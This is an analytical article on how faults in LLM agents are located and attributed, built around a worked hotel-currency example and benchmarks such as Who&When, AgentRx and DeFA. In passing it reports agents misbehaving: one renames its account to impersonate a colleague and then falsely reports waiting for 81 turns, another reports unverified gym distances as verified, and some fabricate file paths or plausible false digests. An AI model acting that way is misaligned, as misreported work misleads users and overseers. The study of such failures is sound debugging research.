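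In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 attempts by language-model agents to find such faults. They ran ten combinations of agent software and model on the same 500 cases. For each case they worked out the path by which the fault had spread, so they could check an agent's explanation as well as its answer. Accuracy fell as the path got longer. The agents were also better at identifying the affected services than at saying which had affected which, even when they had named the right source. In one failed attempt, an agent reached the faulty service but never looked at its measurements, then went back to the service with the symptoms and blamed that one.

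Other benchmarks show a similar gap between answers and explanations. Lu and colleagues cite figures from OpenRCA 2.0, where 76.0 per cent of results named a correct service but only 61.5 per cent followed a verified path to it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tested eleven models on 754 cases from two applications, and the best accuracy was 0.78 on the first and 0.68 on the second. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1 per cent of cases on the first and 29.4 per cent on the second. An engineer deciding whether to restart a service can't easily tell such an answer from a well-supported one.

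*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) lists ways a model's reasoning can go wrong in this task. For example, a model may claim that one event caused an earlier one, or assert a connection that nothing in the alerts supports. Some of these problems seem correctable. Lu and colleagues built a prototype that checks an agent's evidence and conclusions, and it raised the share of correct first answers by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points on two other benchmarks.

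In many of these cases, researchers planted the fault in the system themselves, so they have a reliable answer to check the agent's diagnosis against. But experience with artificial faults in programs suggests that the agent that does best on planted faults may not do best in a real outage.

### What the methods take for granted

Most of these methods assume that a programmer can repeat the run. With a solid fault like the one in `mid()`, the programmer can do so and test one idea after another. Delta debugging and mutation-based localization depend on this most, because they repeat the tests after every change. If a test passes or fails depending on, say, the load on the machine, these methods may attribute the result to an unrelated change. Spectrum-based localization needs only one record of each run, but if the fault is elusive, there may be no failing run to record. Cloud-OpsBench avoids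 the problem by saving the state of the system with the fault in it, so that every model investigates the same incident.

They also need a way to tell right results from wrong ones. Abreu and colleagues compared each faulty program with a correct version, which a programmer looking for a bug doesn't normally have. Tests with wrong expectations can hide a fault. If the tests for the payroll program came from its own specification, which omitted employees who leave in mid-month, the program would overpay those employees and still pass every test, and Tarantula would give every line a score of 0.

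The remaining assumption is that the fault has a location in the program's text. According to Pearson and colleagues, 76 per cent of real repairs involve more than one statement, and in 30 per cent the programmer only adds new code. When a repair only adds code, the faulty program contains no wrong statement to find. In one of their examples, a programmer could have inserted a missing condition in any of three places. They examined every such fault by hand, and in this example they counted all three places as correct.

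Researchers often leave out faults in awkward locations. Abreu and colleagues excluded faults outside the blocks of code that their tool recorded, such as wrong starting values for global variables. *SieveFL* (2026), which tests a language-model technique on Defects4J, follows the usual practice of excluding bugs whose fault lies outside a method body. Excluding these bugs is reasonable for comparing tools that only rank methods, but it makes the task easier than the one programmers face.

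When the fault is in the specification, as in the payroll program, searching the code could at best find where a new condition should go, and only after someone had noticed the overpayment and written a test for it.

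## Applying the terms to an AI agent

The payroll program with a gap in its specification makes the same wrong payment every time, but an AI agent may fill the same kind of gap with something its language model makes up during the run. The terms from 2004 still apply, but people disagree about which one fits a bad step in the agent's reasoning.

### Three nights at the wrong price

Someone asks an agent what three nights at a certain hotel will cost in euros. The hotel charges in dollars, and a dollar is worth 0.90 euros. The following run is invented:

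1. The agent plans to look up the price of one night and multiply it by three.
2. It calls a price tool, which returns "120". The figure is in dollars, but the tool gives no currency.
3. The agent notes "€120 a night".
4. It multiplies by three and gets 360.
5. It answers "€360".

Three nights cost $360, or €324, so the answer is €36 too high. The failure happens in step 5, when the agent delivers the answer. It is a content failure, and it is unsignaled because nothing warns the user that the figure is wrong.

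There are at least two errors. The note should say €108 a night, and the 360, which the agent treats as euros, should be 324. The first error caused the second by internal propagation. The multiplication is correct, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. The "120" from step 2 is harder to classify. It is the true price in dollars, and it becomes wrong only when the agent puts a euro sign in front of it. But if the tool's function is to state a price, it has arguably already failed by returning a bare number.

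There are three candidate faults:

- the tool's output, which has no currency;
- the prompt, which never asks the agent to check units;
- the model's habit of filling a gap with whatever seems likely.

Each of them probably passes the but-for test, though a model that receives "120 USD" could still fail to convert it. As with the cash machine, different people can change different causes. The tool's developer can add the currency, the agent's developer can change the prompt, and only the company that trained the model can do much about its habits.

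All three faults are dormant if the hotel is in Lisbon and charges in euros. The tool again returns "120", the agent notes "€120 a night", and €360 is the right answer. The same thing happens in `mid()` for the input (3,3,5), where the faulty line runs but leaves the state correct. But the agent had no more reason to add the euro sign in Lisbon than anywhere else. Under the 2004 definition, an error is a deviation from the correct state, regardless of whether the system had any reason for that state. A developer who wants to catch the agent's habit of assuming a currency before it does harm therefore has to look for unsupported statements, including true ones.

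### Is the bad step a fault or an error?

Strictly speaking, the note from step 3, "€120 a night", is an error because it is a wrong part of the agent's state that can lead to a failure. This assumes that the note reflects how the model reached its answer, which is not always true. The step itself is an event, so "mistake" is a better word for it. On this view, correcting the note repairs this run but not whatever caused the note.

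Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, offer some evidence about how much that matters. They took their definitions from the 2004 paper and had a language model annotate the records of 95 failed multi-agent runs. In 35 runs, restoring the agent's own state to just before the trouble began would have been enough to recover. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, and a restored agent would have repeated it. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgements, and no human checked how reliable the annotations were. In the hotel run, going back to just before step 3 would give the model the same "120" and the same prompt.

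The answer changes if an investigator treats the model as a component. The model then delivers "€120 a night" to its user, the harness. If this is incorrect service, the model has failed, and its failure is a fault for the agent, just as the bank computer's wrong balance was a fault for the cash machine. This description helps a developer who is choosing between models or considering a check between the model and the rest of the agent.

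The harness is also a component that can fail. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of one system and found that in 26 of them a content filter at the model's provider had rejected a request from the coordinating agent and ended the run. In 25 of these, the script that ran the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The original labellers blamed a different agent in 21 of the 25. Some of those agents may well have made mistakes earlier, but none of them produced the answer. This finding comes from a plain text search, so it doesn't depend on the language model's annotations.

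Much of the literature on agents skips the distinction and treats the step as the root cause. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, take their definition of failure from the 2004 paper but define a fault as "the root cause of a failure", with no error in between. *AgentHallu* (2026) is a benchmark for finding the "responsible step" behind false statements in agents' runs. Treating the step as the root cause is convenient for someone debugging a single run. Step 3 is a good place to look, and it counts as a decisive error because changing the note to "$120 a night" would probably have led to the right answer.

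But a step is already over and can't be repaired, so preventing the next wrong price means changing something that still exists, such as the tool, the prompt, the harness or the model. Step 1 is a candidate as well as step 3, since a plan that included checking the currency would also have prevented the failure. Wang and colleagues compared the point where they thought each run went wrong with the decisive step that people had labelled. Their point was earlier in 37 of 88 runs, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the agent merely acted on it in the labelled step. The two coincided in 40 runs, and theirs was later in 11.

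Even Wang and colleagues' list of fault types consists mostly of steps. Wrong decisions account for 42 per cent of the faults, fabrications for 26 per cent, and misread or dropped observations for 11 per cent. This is consistent with their definitions if the model is a component. It may also reflect their data, because a run's record contains its steps but not the model's training.

The strict usage seems best for someone who has to prevent the next failure. In that usage, the note is an error, the step is a mistake, and a fault is something that remains after the failure. Calling the model's failure a fault is just as correct, provided the writer says that the model is the component in question.

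### A component without a full specification

We can be certain that the model failed in step 3 only if we know what it should have done. Avižienis and colleagues warned in 2004 that off-the-shelf components may come with incomplete or incorrect specifications. A language model is an extreme case, because it accepts almost any text and no document lists the right response to each input.

Judging service by its function works well enough for the final answer, since the user wanted the price in euros and got a wrong one. It helps less with the steps in between, because whether the agent should have asked about the currency, looked it up or guessed depends on what the user needed. Someone planning a rough budget might not mind an extra €36 and might find the question annoying.

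A developer can at least specify individual tasks. Wang and colleagues write a task's specification as S = (G, I, A, B). G is a test that the final state must pass, I is a set of conditions that must hold along the way, A is the set of permitted actions, and B is a budget. For the hotel, G could require the correct total in euros, and I could require every amount to keep the currency from its source. The bare "120" would break that condition in step 2, before the model had written anything about it. A could allow the agent to look up prices but not book a room, and B could allow it ten tool calls.

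Someone still has to think of the right conditions in advance. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Hardly anyone listing forbidden actions would have thought to include renaming the account, but a list of permitted actions would have excluded it without anyone having to foresee it.

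### Runs that do not repeat

A language model usually generates text partly at random, so the same request might produce "€120 a night" today and "120, currency not stated" tomorrow. The tool and the prompt haven't changed, so their faults are permanent, but whether they become active depends on chance as well as on the input. In the 2004 scheme they would count as elusive. A developer who repeats the request once and gets €324 learns very little, and would do better to repeat it 20 times and count the results.

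This makes it harder to define a repair. Diallo and colleagues' definition for deterministic programs compares the sets of inputs that the old and new versions handle correctly. For an agent, the comparison would have to use success rates. If r(x) is the old version's success rate on request x and r′(x) is the new one's, the new version is strictly more correct when r′(x) ≥ r(x) for every request and r′(x) > r(x) for at least one.

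Suppose the hotel agent gets dollar prices right in 2 runs out of 20 and euro prices right in 19 out of 20. After the developer adds "always check the currency" to the prompt, it gets dollar prices right in 18 runs and euro prices right in 17, because it now sometimes converts a price that was already in euros. By the strict definition, this change did not remove a fault, since the new version is worse at something. Most developers would keep the change anyway. With only 20 runs, the drop from 19 to 17 may be due to chance.

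Retrying often gets ordinary software past an elusive fault, but it is less reliable for an agent. An agent that retries with the same notes still has "€120 a night" in them. In 34 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents responded to trouble, usually with a new plan or another attempt. None of these responses removed the wrong state completely, and only four removed part of it.

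Retrying can also do damage if the agent acts on the outside world. Ordinary software can attach a key to a payment request so that the receiving service can detect and ignore a repeat. But an agent's model writes the request again for each retry, and Wang and colleagues point out that a key derived from the first version may not match one derived from the second. If the hotel agent could make bookings and a confirmation were lost, the agent might retry and book a second room.

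### Faults with no line to point at

The model's tendency to fill gaps comes from its weights, the numbers, often billions, that training adjusts. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) observed in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* that a neural network may misbehave because of its training even when the code that builds it has no bugs. Their examples are badly chosen learning settings and unrepresentative training data.

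A spectrum-based method would not help find such a fault. In many models every run, passing or failing, uses all the weights, so Tarantula would give every weight a score of 0.50. There is also no line of code that reads "if the currency is missing, assume euros".

The 2004 definition of a fault doesn't require a line of code, so an investigator can still locate the fault in the model and call it a permanent development fault. This diagnosis is very coarse. The agent's developer can act on it by replacing the whole model or guarding against its mistakes. The company that trained the model can train it further, but this may also change its behavior on other requests, as the new prompt did.

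### When everything works as designed

Car makers have a similar problem with automated driving. A camera system can work exactly as designed and still miss an obstacle because of rain. The standard ISO 21448 calls the weakness behind such hazardous behaviour a functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that expose it a triggering condition. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) gives an example in which rain is the triggering condition, and suggests switching on a different kind of sensor.

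ISO 21448 recognises two kinds of insufficiency, which *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) illustrates with driving functions. A specification insufficiency might be an incomplete rule about the distance to keep from the car in front. A performance insufficiency might be a radar's limited range. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO 21448 opposes treating insufficiencies as equivalent to the faults of ISO 26262, another car-safety standard, because they need different measures. One drawback of this separation is the extra work of keeping the two frameworks consistent.

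In the hotel run, the prompt that doesn't mention units is a specification insufficiency, the model's habit is a performance insufficiency, and a price without a currency is the triggering condition. The insufficiencies and their triggering condition are much like a dormant fault and its activation pattern, and the 2004 scheme can describe the same situation without the new terms. The gap in the prompt would be a specification fault, and choosing an unsuitable model could be a bad decision during development.

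The car standard's terms are still useful for a weakness that nobody on the project can remove. The hotel agent's developer can't retrain the model, but can list the conditions under which the model tends to guess and then avoid them, for example by accepting prices only from tools that also return the currency. The phrase "worked as designed" can mislead if someone takes it to mean that nothing failed, because the user still got the wrong price.

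### What developers find and repair

Most of the faults that developers repair in agent software are more ordinary than a model's habits. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected closed problem reports and accepted code changes from 40 public repositories, all of them Python projects. They used keywords and then a language model, GPT-4.1, to filter out unrelated material. This left 13,602 items, from which they drew a sample of 385 faults to study by hand. They sorted these into 34 types in four groups:

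| Group | Faults | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoning and control | 86 | wrong model settings, miscounted text length, faulty rules for stopping or delegating |
| Context and memory | 67 | input that the software parses, checks or converts wrongly |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | wrong file paths, missing passwords, malformed requests |
| Infrastructure | 155 | incompatible software packages, badly handled exceptions |

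(The groups add up to 370, not 385.) The most common root cause, at 28.0 per cent, was a mismatch between the data format one component produced and the format the next expected. Changes in the packages the software depends on came next at 21.9 per cent, followed by the complexity of managing the agent's state (14.1 per cent) and unstable interfaces to models (11.6 per cent).

Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 developers, who rated the fault types an average of 3.97 out of 5 for relevance to their work. Of the developers, 83.8 per cent said that the scheme covered the faults they had encountered. The survey is good evidence that developers encounter the listed faults, but not that these faults are the main reason agents give wrong answers.

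Most of the faults are in the harness or other code around the model. Even the group for reasoning and control includes a project that looked for a template file in the wrong place. Only 24 faults in the sample showed up as odd behaviour by an agent, such as repeating steps or ignoring its role. One survey respondent wanted a separate category for cases where "the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong", which describes the hotel run well.

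The sampling method probably explains much of this. The sample included a fault only if a software project had closed a report of it or someone had changed the project's code. A user who paid too much for a hotel would be unlikely to file a report, and the project couldn't have repaired the model's weights even if they had. The filtering also removed problems that nobody could reproduce. Humbatova and colleagues anticipated this bias in their study of neural networks, so they interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners in addition to reading repositories and a programmers' forum. The interviews supplied 226 of their 375 relevant faults.

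Wang and colleagues found almost the opposite in a sample of 95 failed runs, where 65 went wrong because of a bad decision or a fabrication and only 7 because of a fault in an interface. They use "fault" for where a run went wrong, while the other study uses it for what developers repaired, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared directly.

The hotel run partly resembles the data mismatches, since a tool produced less than the next component needed. In ordinary software, the next component is often strict. A program that requires a currency would reject "120" and stop with an error message, which is one reason these faults appear so often in problem reports. A language model accepts the number and carries on. If a developer put a strict check between the tool and the model, the run would halt and warn the user that it had no price, instead of giving a wrong one.

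Some symptoms are also better guides to their cause than others. A changed dependency was the root cause of 93 per cent of package installation failures, while the handling of state, the most common root cause of odd agent behaviour, accounted for only half of those cases.

### When an error message becomes a story

A warning inside the system doesn't always help. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks, it had 22 incidents in which all the automatic checks passed. In four of them, the system turned an internal problem into a believable false statement and gave it to the user. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible".

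One of the four began with a nightly job in which a language model looked for themes in about 290 saved notes. A malformed character cut a request short, and the software that passed requests to the model rejected it with an HTTP 400 (bad request) error. The logging function then wrote the error message to the same channel as the job's results, so a store meant for findings filled up with error messages. The next call asked a model to find themes in that store. The model produced a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest.

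In the terms of the 2004 taxonomy, the malformed character was an external fault, and the logging function contained the vulnerability that let the character do harm. The messages in the store were errors, and the digest was the failure. Wu says that every component behaved as designed, but elsewhere calls the logging a bug. Both can be true because the design itself can be the fault. The most important repair, a single code change, was to send the logging function's messages to a separate channel.

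For the user, the digest was an unsignaled content failure, like a payslip with the wrong total. Unusually, the system had already detected an error, but the next step treated the error message as data. A payroll program that received "HTTP Error 400" in place of a salary would probably stop because it can't do arithmetic on text, but a language model can continue from almost any text. So "fail-plausible" seems to describe a way a detected error becomes an unsignaled failure, more than a new kind of failure.

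One of the four incidents suggests that ordinary code can also cause this class of failure, which Wu believes is specific to systems based on language models. When a call to the model failed during a weekly review, an ordinary script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had done its work. The difference may be that a model can produce plausible text about a problem nobody foresaw, without anyone having to write a script for it.

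In another incident, the system saved an automatic alert in the user's chat history. When the user later asked an unrelated question, the model told them to give a scheduled program full access to the disk. Weeks afterwards, this advice turned out to be relevant to a real problem elsewhere in the system. Wu still counts it as a fabrication, like the euro sign in Lisbon, because the model had no grounds for it at the time.

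These incidents come from one system with one human operator, who investigated them and drafted the paper with the help of an AI model. Nobody independent checked the classification. The incidents show that such failures happen, but not how common they are. A person found about 70 per cent of the silent failures by reading the system's output and noticing something odd. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none of them, though partly because a failure that a test caught would not have been silent. The hotel guest would have had little chance of noticing anything wrong, since €360 is an ordinary price for three nights.

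## Finding the step where an agent's run went wrong

If the hotel guest does notice the mistake, the agent's developer receives a complaint about €360 and a trajectory to search. Five steps are quick to read, but real trajectories can have more than a hundred. Researchers call the task of naming the responsible agent and step failure attribution. Many of them start from the definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*

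### The decisive error

The definition covers teams of agents that take turns, so that exactly one agent acts at each step. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in a run, and Z(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. To test a mistake by agent i at step t, an investigator replaces that one action with a correct one. The earlier steps stay as they were, and the later ones change "to ensure correctness". This gives a new trajectory, τ′. The mistake is a decisive error if the original run failed and the new one succeeds:

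```
Δ(i,t) = 1   if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0
Δ(i,t) = 0   otherwise
```

A run can contain several decisive errors, and Zhang and colleagues then choose the earliest.

In the hotel run, an investigator could replace the note in step 3, "€120 a night", with "$120 a night". The agent would then convert the price in the later steps and arrive at €324, so step 3 is a decisive error. Step 5 is also a decisive error, because an agent that answered "€324" there would have succeeded whatever its notes contained. The definition needs the rule about the earliest step because an investigator could otherwise almost always choose the last one.

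Step 1 comes before both, so step 3 is the answer only if the original plan wasn't a mistake. The plan seems reasonable, since most price tools presumably state a currency, but someone has to judge which actions were mistakes before applying the definition.

### Mistakes that the agents repaired

The words "to ensure correctness" cause a problem. If the investigator corrects every later mistake along with the one under test, the new run is guaranteed to succeed as long as success was still possible at that point. Every such mistake then counts as decisive, so the earliest decisive error is the first mistake, even if the agents noticed and corrected it.

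Suppose the hotel agent notes "€120 a night", then finds the currency on the hotel's page and corrects the note to €108. It multiplies by three and gets 324, but swaps two digits and answers "€342". The first note had no effect on this answer. But if the investigator replaces that note and corrects every later step, the answer becomes €324, so the first note is the earliest decisive error.

The investigator could instead change the later steps only where the correction affects them. The swapped digits would then stay, so the run would still fail, and only the final answer would be decisive. But if the agent never corrected its note and also multiplied by four instead of three, fixing either mistake alone would still leave a wrong price. Under this reading, the run would have no decisive error. The but-for test failed in the same way for the two arsonists.

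Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, look for a different step. Their critical failure is the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. This rule passes over mistakes that the agent repaired, and it still gives an answer when there are two independent mistakes:

| Run | Every later mistake corrected too | Only the consequences corrected | Earliest failure without recovery |
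|---|---|---|---|
| The original hotel run | the note | the note | the note |
| Note repaired, digits swapped in the answer | the note | the answer | the answer |
| Note never repaired, and multiplied by four | the note | none | the note |

Barke and colleagues also call their target the first unrecoverable failure, which could mean something different from the rule their annotators followed. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, which introduces the same work, describes it as "the exact moment a trajectory becomes unrecoverable". Taken literally, that would be step 5 of the hotel run, because the agent could still have looked up the currency until it answered. Under the annotators' rule it is step 3, because the agent could have recovered from that error but didn't. The annotators' rule is probably more useful to a developer, since the literal reading would place the failure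 at the final step in most runs that end in a wrong answer. The literal reading would suit a run in which the agent had just made a booking it couldn't cancel.

Some of the published labels mark mistakes that agents later repaired. In one run that Barke and colleagues checked, the labelled step was a failure, but the coordinating agent recovered by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent made up a file path. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, make the same complaint about the labels and expect the problem to grow, because more capable agents repair more of their early mistakes.

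### The Who&When benchmark

These labels come from Who&When, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published with their definition. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The tasks are questions that require several steps and tools such as web search. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled a team of agents for the question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. The runs with algorithm-built teams have at most 10 steps, while those from Magentic-One have 5 to 130.

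Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the labels. When a browsing agent failed to find something, they had to visit the websites to see whether the information was there. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. They discussed the uncertain ones until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. They worked from the logs, so the labels are their judgements of what a correction would have done. When a run contained several mistakes, they had to choose the most serious one, which isn't quite what the formal definition requires.

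Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a language model, GPT-4o, find the labelled step:

- All at once, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step, it reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- With binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

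Reading the whole run at once was the best method for naming the right agent, which it did in 53.5 per cent of cases, and going step by step was the best for naming the right step, which it did in 14.2 per cent. Each figure is an average over the short and long runs, with and without the method being given the correct answer to the original question.

Choosing a step at random would have been right 19.1 per cent of the time on the short runs and 4.2 per cent on the long ones, an average of 11.6. The best method was slightly better than guessing. Reading the whole log at once was worse than guessing, with 8.7 per cent right. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost none of the labelled steps.

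The methods looked more useful when Zhang and colleagues added up the results for all the Magentic-One runs. All three most often identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the failure, and it was also the agent most often labeled as responsible, so a developer might reasonably conclude that it needs the most work. But this agreement is weak evidence of a correct diagnosis, because Wang and colleagues found that no agent had written the final answer in many of these runs.

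### Where faults enter a run

Wang and colleagues also recorded where each of their 95 failed runs began to go wrong, which was usually early. In the Who&When runs, the median starting point was 18 per cent of the way through. The median distance from there to the visible failure was 5.5 steps, or two thirds of the run.

Of the 95 faults, 34 entered while an agent was carrying out an action and 24 while it was planning or choosing one. Another 10 entered when an agent took in a result, and 9 when it checked its work. Thirteen of the remaining 18 entered before the work had properly begun. In 10 of those 13, a manager agent had garbled the question or replaced it with a different one when briefing its team, so the agents that produced the answer never saw the original.

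In 71 runs, the first thing to go wrong was the agent's own plan, facts or beliefs, rather than a tool, a file or a message between agents. Wrong decisions were the most common kind of fault, followed by fabrications. In one kind of fabrication, the agent passed a tool a placeholder, such as an unfilled file path, and the tool reported success. Fabrications were the first fault in 39 per cent of the short runs by generated teams but only 7 per cent of the Magentic-One runs.

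Wang and colleagues' starting point was within one step of the Who&When label in 52 of 88 runs, more often on the short runs (66 per cent) than on the long ones (45 per cent). In the 37 runs where they placed the fault earlier than the label, the median difference was three steps. They looked for the first wrong state that led to the failure, while the label marks a step whose correction would have prevented the failure, so an earlier placement doesn't necessarily contradict the label.

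The 11 runs where they placed the fault later are harder to reconcile. They checked each run by hand, and in most, the labelled step was an error that the agents went on to repair, but a different, uncorrected fault then reached the final answer. So at least some of the labels fit the reading that assumes every later mistake is corrected.

They also found a second, causally independent fault whose effects reached the failure in 34 of the 95 runs. In 8 of these, the second fault was in the harness. If each fault alone was enough to ruin the answer, correcting one step would not have saved the run, and there would be no single decisive step to find. This could be true of all 34 runs, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether each fault was sufficient.

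Their results depend on a language model's reading of the logs, so they can't establish that the original labels are wrong. But three groups of researchers have now reported repaired mistakes among the labels, so the problem probably isn't limited to one unusual run.

In 68 of the runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on it in only 7. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent, meant to verify the distances to some gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Someone who later checks the trajectory for such contradictions therefore has a good chance of finding something the agents missed.

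### Checking constraints

AgentRx, built by Barke and colleagues, looks for contradictions by writing constraints and checking each step against them. It first converts the run's log into a standard format. A language model then writes the constraints, basing some on the tool descriptions and any written policy, and others on what has happened in the run so far. Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then hold. Ordinary code checks the constraints that involve exact values, and a language model checks the rest. AgentRx records the violations and their evidence in a separate log, which a language model uses to choose the critical step and one of nine failure categories.

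In one run, a shop assistant agent looked up a product and reported "11 available T-shirt options". AgentRx generated a constraint that checked this number against the count of options in the tool's reply. The numbers differed, so the violation identified the exact step. Step 3 of the hotel run would violate a similar constraint requiring that any currency the agent writes with an amount also appear in the source of that amount.

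Barke and colleagues tested the system on 170 failed runs that they had labelled according to their own definition. Three annotators agreed closely on the categories in a sample of 30 (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table gives the percentage of runs in which GPT-5 found the labelled step, first as a plain judge and then in the best AgentRx configuration:

| Runs | Number | Median steps | Judge alone | AgentRx |
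|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shop (τ-bench) | 39 | 36 | 29.9 | 42.7 |
| Cloud incidents (Flash) | 42 | 3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 32.6 | 36.4 |
| Samples from two earlier benchmarks | 45 | 10 | 51.9 | 61.5 |

The improvement is clear on the shop tasks, where the model can turn a written policy into rules. The high score on cloud incidents is due more to the short runs, since a guess among three steps would often be right. The best configuration there didn't use the constraints, only a checklist of questions about each category. Choosing the best configuration separately for each row also somewhat inflates the scores in the last column.

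AgentRx can identify a real violation that isn't the root cause of the failure. In a Magentic-One run, the orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and based its plan on that assumption. AgentRx pointed to step 51, where a safety filter blocked a request and the orchestrator gave an unsupported answer. That was a consequence of the earlier mistake. The constraints can show that a step broke a rule, but a language model still decides which violation caused the failure.

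### Following dependencies

A graph of which steps used which earlier results could help to separate causes from consequences. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, build one in several stages:

1. They link steps that belong together by convention, such as a tool request and its result. A language model writes the matching rules, and ordinary code applies them.
2. They divide a long run into segments. The model reads one segment in full, with summaries of the others, and links each step to the earlier content it used.
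3. The model lists suspicious steps in each segment.
4. It traces each of them back to its sources and forward to its effects, and notes whether later steps repeated the error, made it worse or corrected it.
5. A final judge chooses the decisive error. It considers whether a correct action was possible at that point and whether the run would then have succeeded.

This is much like program slicing, except that a language model has to infer most of the dependencies from text. The final judge also considers what would happen if execution continued from the corrected state, so the system doesn't simply treat every later mistake as corrected.

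In their example, a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings shared. A browsing agent fetched one of the tables at step 12, an assistant compared the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five. The links ran from step 12 to 16 to 19. The correct answer was six. The table listed *Demon Slayer* tenth, but the assistant left it out and took the eleventh film instead. Step 19 counted the resulting list correctly, so looking at that step alone would not have shown where the error began. DeFA chose step 16, which matched the label.

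On all 184 Who&When runs, DeFA found the labelled step in 52.7 per cent with the language model GLM-5.2, and in 48.9 and 50.0 per cent with two other models. The best of seven rival methods reached 43.5 per cent with GLM-5.2. The links that show how errors spread seem to help the final judge choose a step, since removing them while giving the judge the same steps to choose from lowered DeFA's score from 52.7 to 40.2 per cent. However, in 16.8 per cent of runs the labelled step was not among those given to the final judge, and DeFA found the labelled step in only 17.2 per cent of runs with 33 or more steps.

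DeFA's advantage also depends on how exact the answer has to be. With GLM-5.2, the simpler method of reading the whole log at once found the exact step in 17.9 per cent of runs, far fewer than DeFA. But it came within one step in 46.7 per cent, against 57.1 for DeFA, and within three steps in 68.5 per cent, against 71.7. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the simpler method came within three steps slightly more often than DeFA. A developer who is going to read the surrounding steps anyway would gain little from the extra work.

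Deng and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses were useful by feeding them into an existing system that learns written advice from failed runs, in this case on spreadsheet tasks. Accuracy on 100 new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's own diagnoses. This is better evidence of practical value than agreement with labels, though it doesn't show that any particular diagnosis was right.

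### Looking for unread evidence

The logs in Who&When are short by current standards. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), compared with 2,400 in the part of Who&When they used. A model that has to open files one after another in a record this long tends to settle on the first plausible explanation and leave the rest unread.

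Raj and colleagues' method, Continual Search, starts with an ordinary diagnosis by a language model that can read the files. In three further turns, the model has to challenge its own answer and look for evidence it hasn't examined yet. It therefore searches mainly through the record, and comes up with new explanations only as it reads more. For comparison, Raj and colleagues also prompted the model to reconsider the same first answer without asking it to find new evidence.

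On the 50 long runs, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 at first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. After four turns it scored 0.608 with Continual Search, which instructs the model to look for new evidence, but only 0.479 when it just reconsidered. GPT-5.5 rose from 0.356 to 0.569 with either method. On another benchmark with long logs, a majority vote of four separate diagnoses cost nearly twice as much as Continual Search and scored lower than a single diagnosis.

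The extra turns hurt results on short logs, which the model had mostly read already. On the short Who&When runs, GPT-5.5's score fell from 51.6 to 43.7 per cent and Opus 4.8's from 37.3 to 34.9. The model had little left to find, so the instruction to challenge the answer probably just pushed it to change that answer.

Continual Search also helped find failures that the agent didn't cause. In some of the 50 runs, the task or its grading program was defective. The first diagnosis found 5 per cent of these defects, and one more turn raised this to 50 per cent without any false alarms. Who&When has no label for such cases, because every run in it must have a responsible agent.

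*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) also allows for causes outside the agents. The system lists every component that could have failed, including software, hardware and people. Each agent in the run then reviews its own behaviour and votes in private. The votes identify a component but not a step. Private voting did better than a single outside judge in all nine combinations of model and benchmark tested. When the agents read one another's reviews before voting, they tended to agree on the wrong component, and letting them question one another didn't make up for this.

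### How accurate the methods are now

Newer language models get better results even without a special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several of them directly on Who&When. The table below gives the best results for finding the exact step, alongside the earlier figures.

| Runs | Method | Model | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
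|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, average of short and long | best prompts of 2025 | GPT-4o | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| Who&When, all 184 | all at once | GLM-5.2 | 62.5 | 17.9 |
| Who&When, all 184 | DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3 | 52.7 |
| Who&When, short runs | direct prompt | GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 |
| Who&When, long runs | direct prompt | Opus 4.8 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
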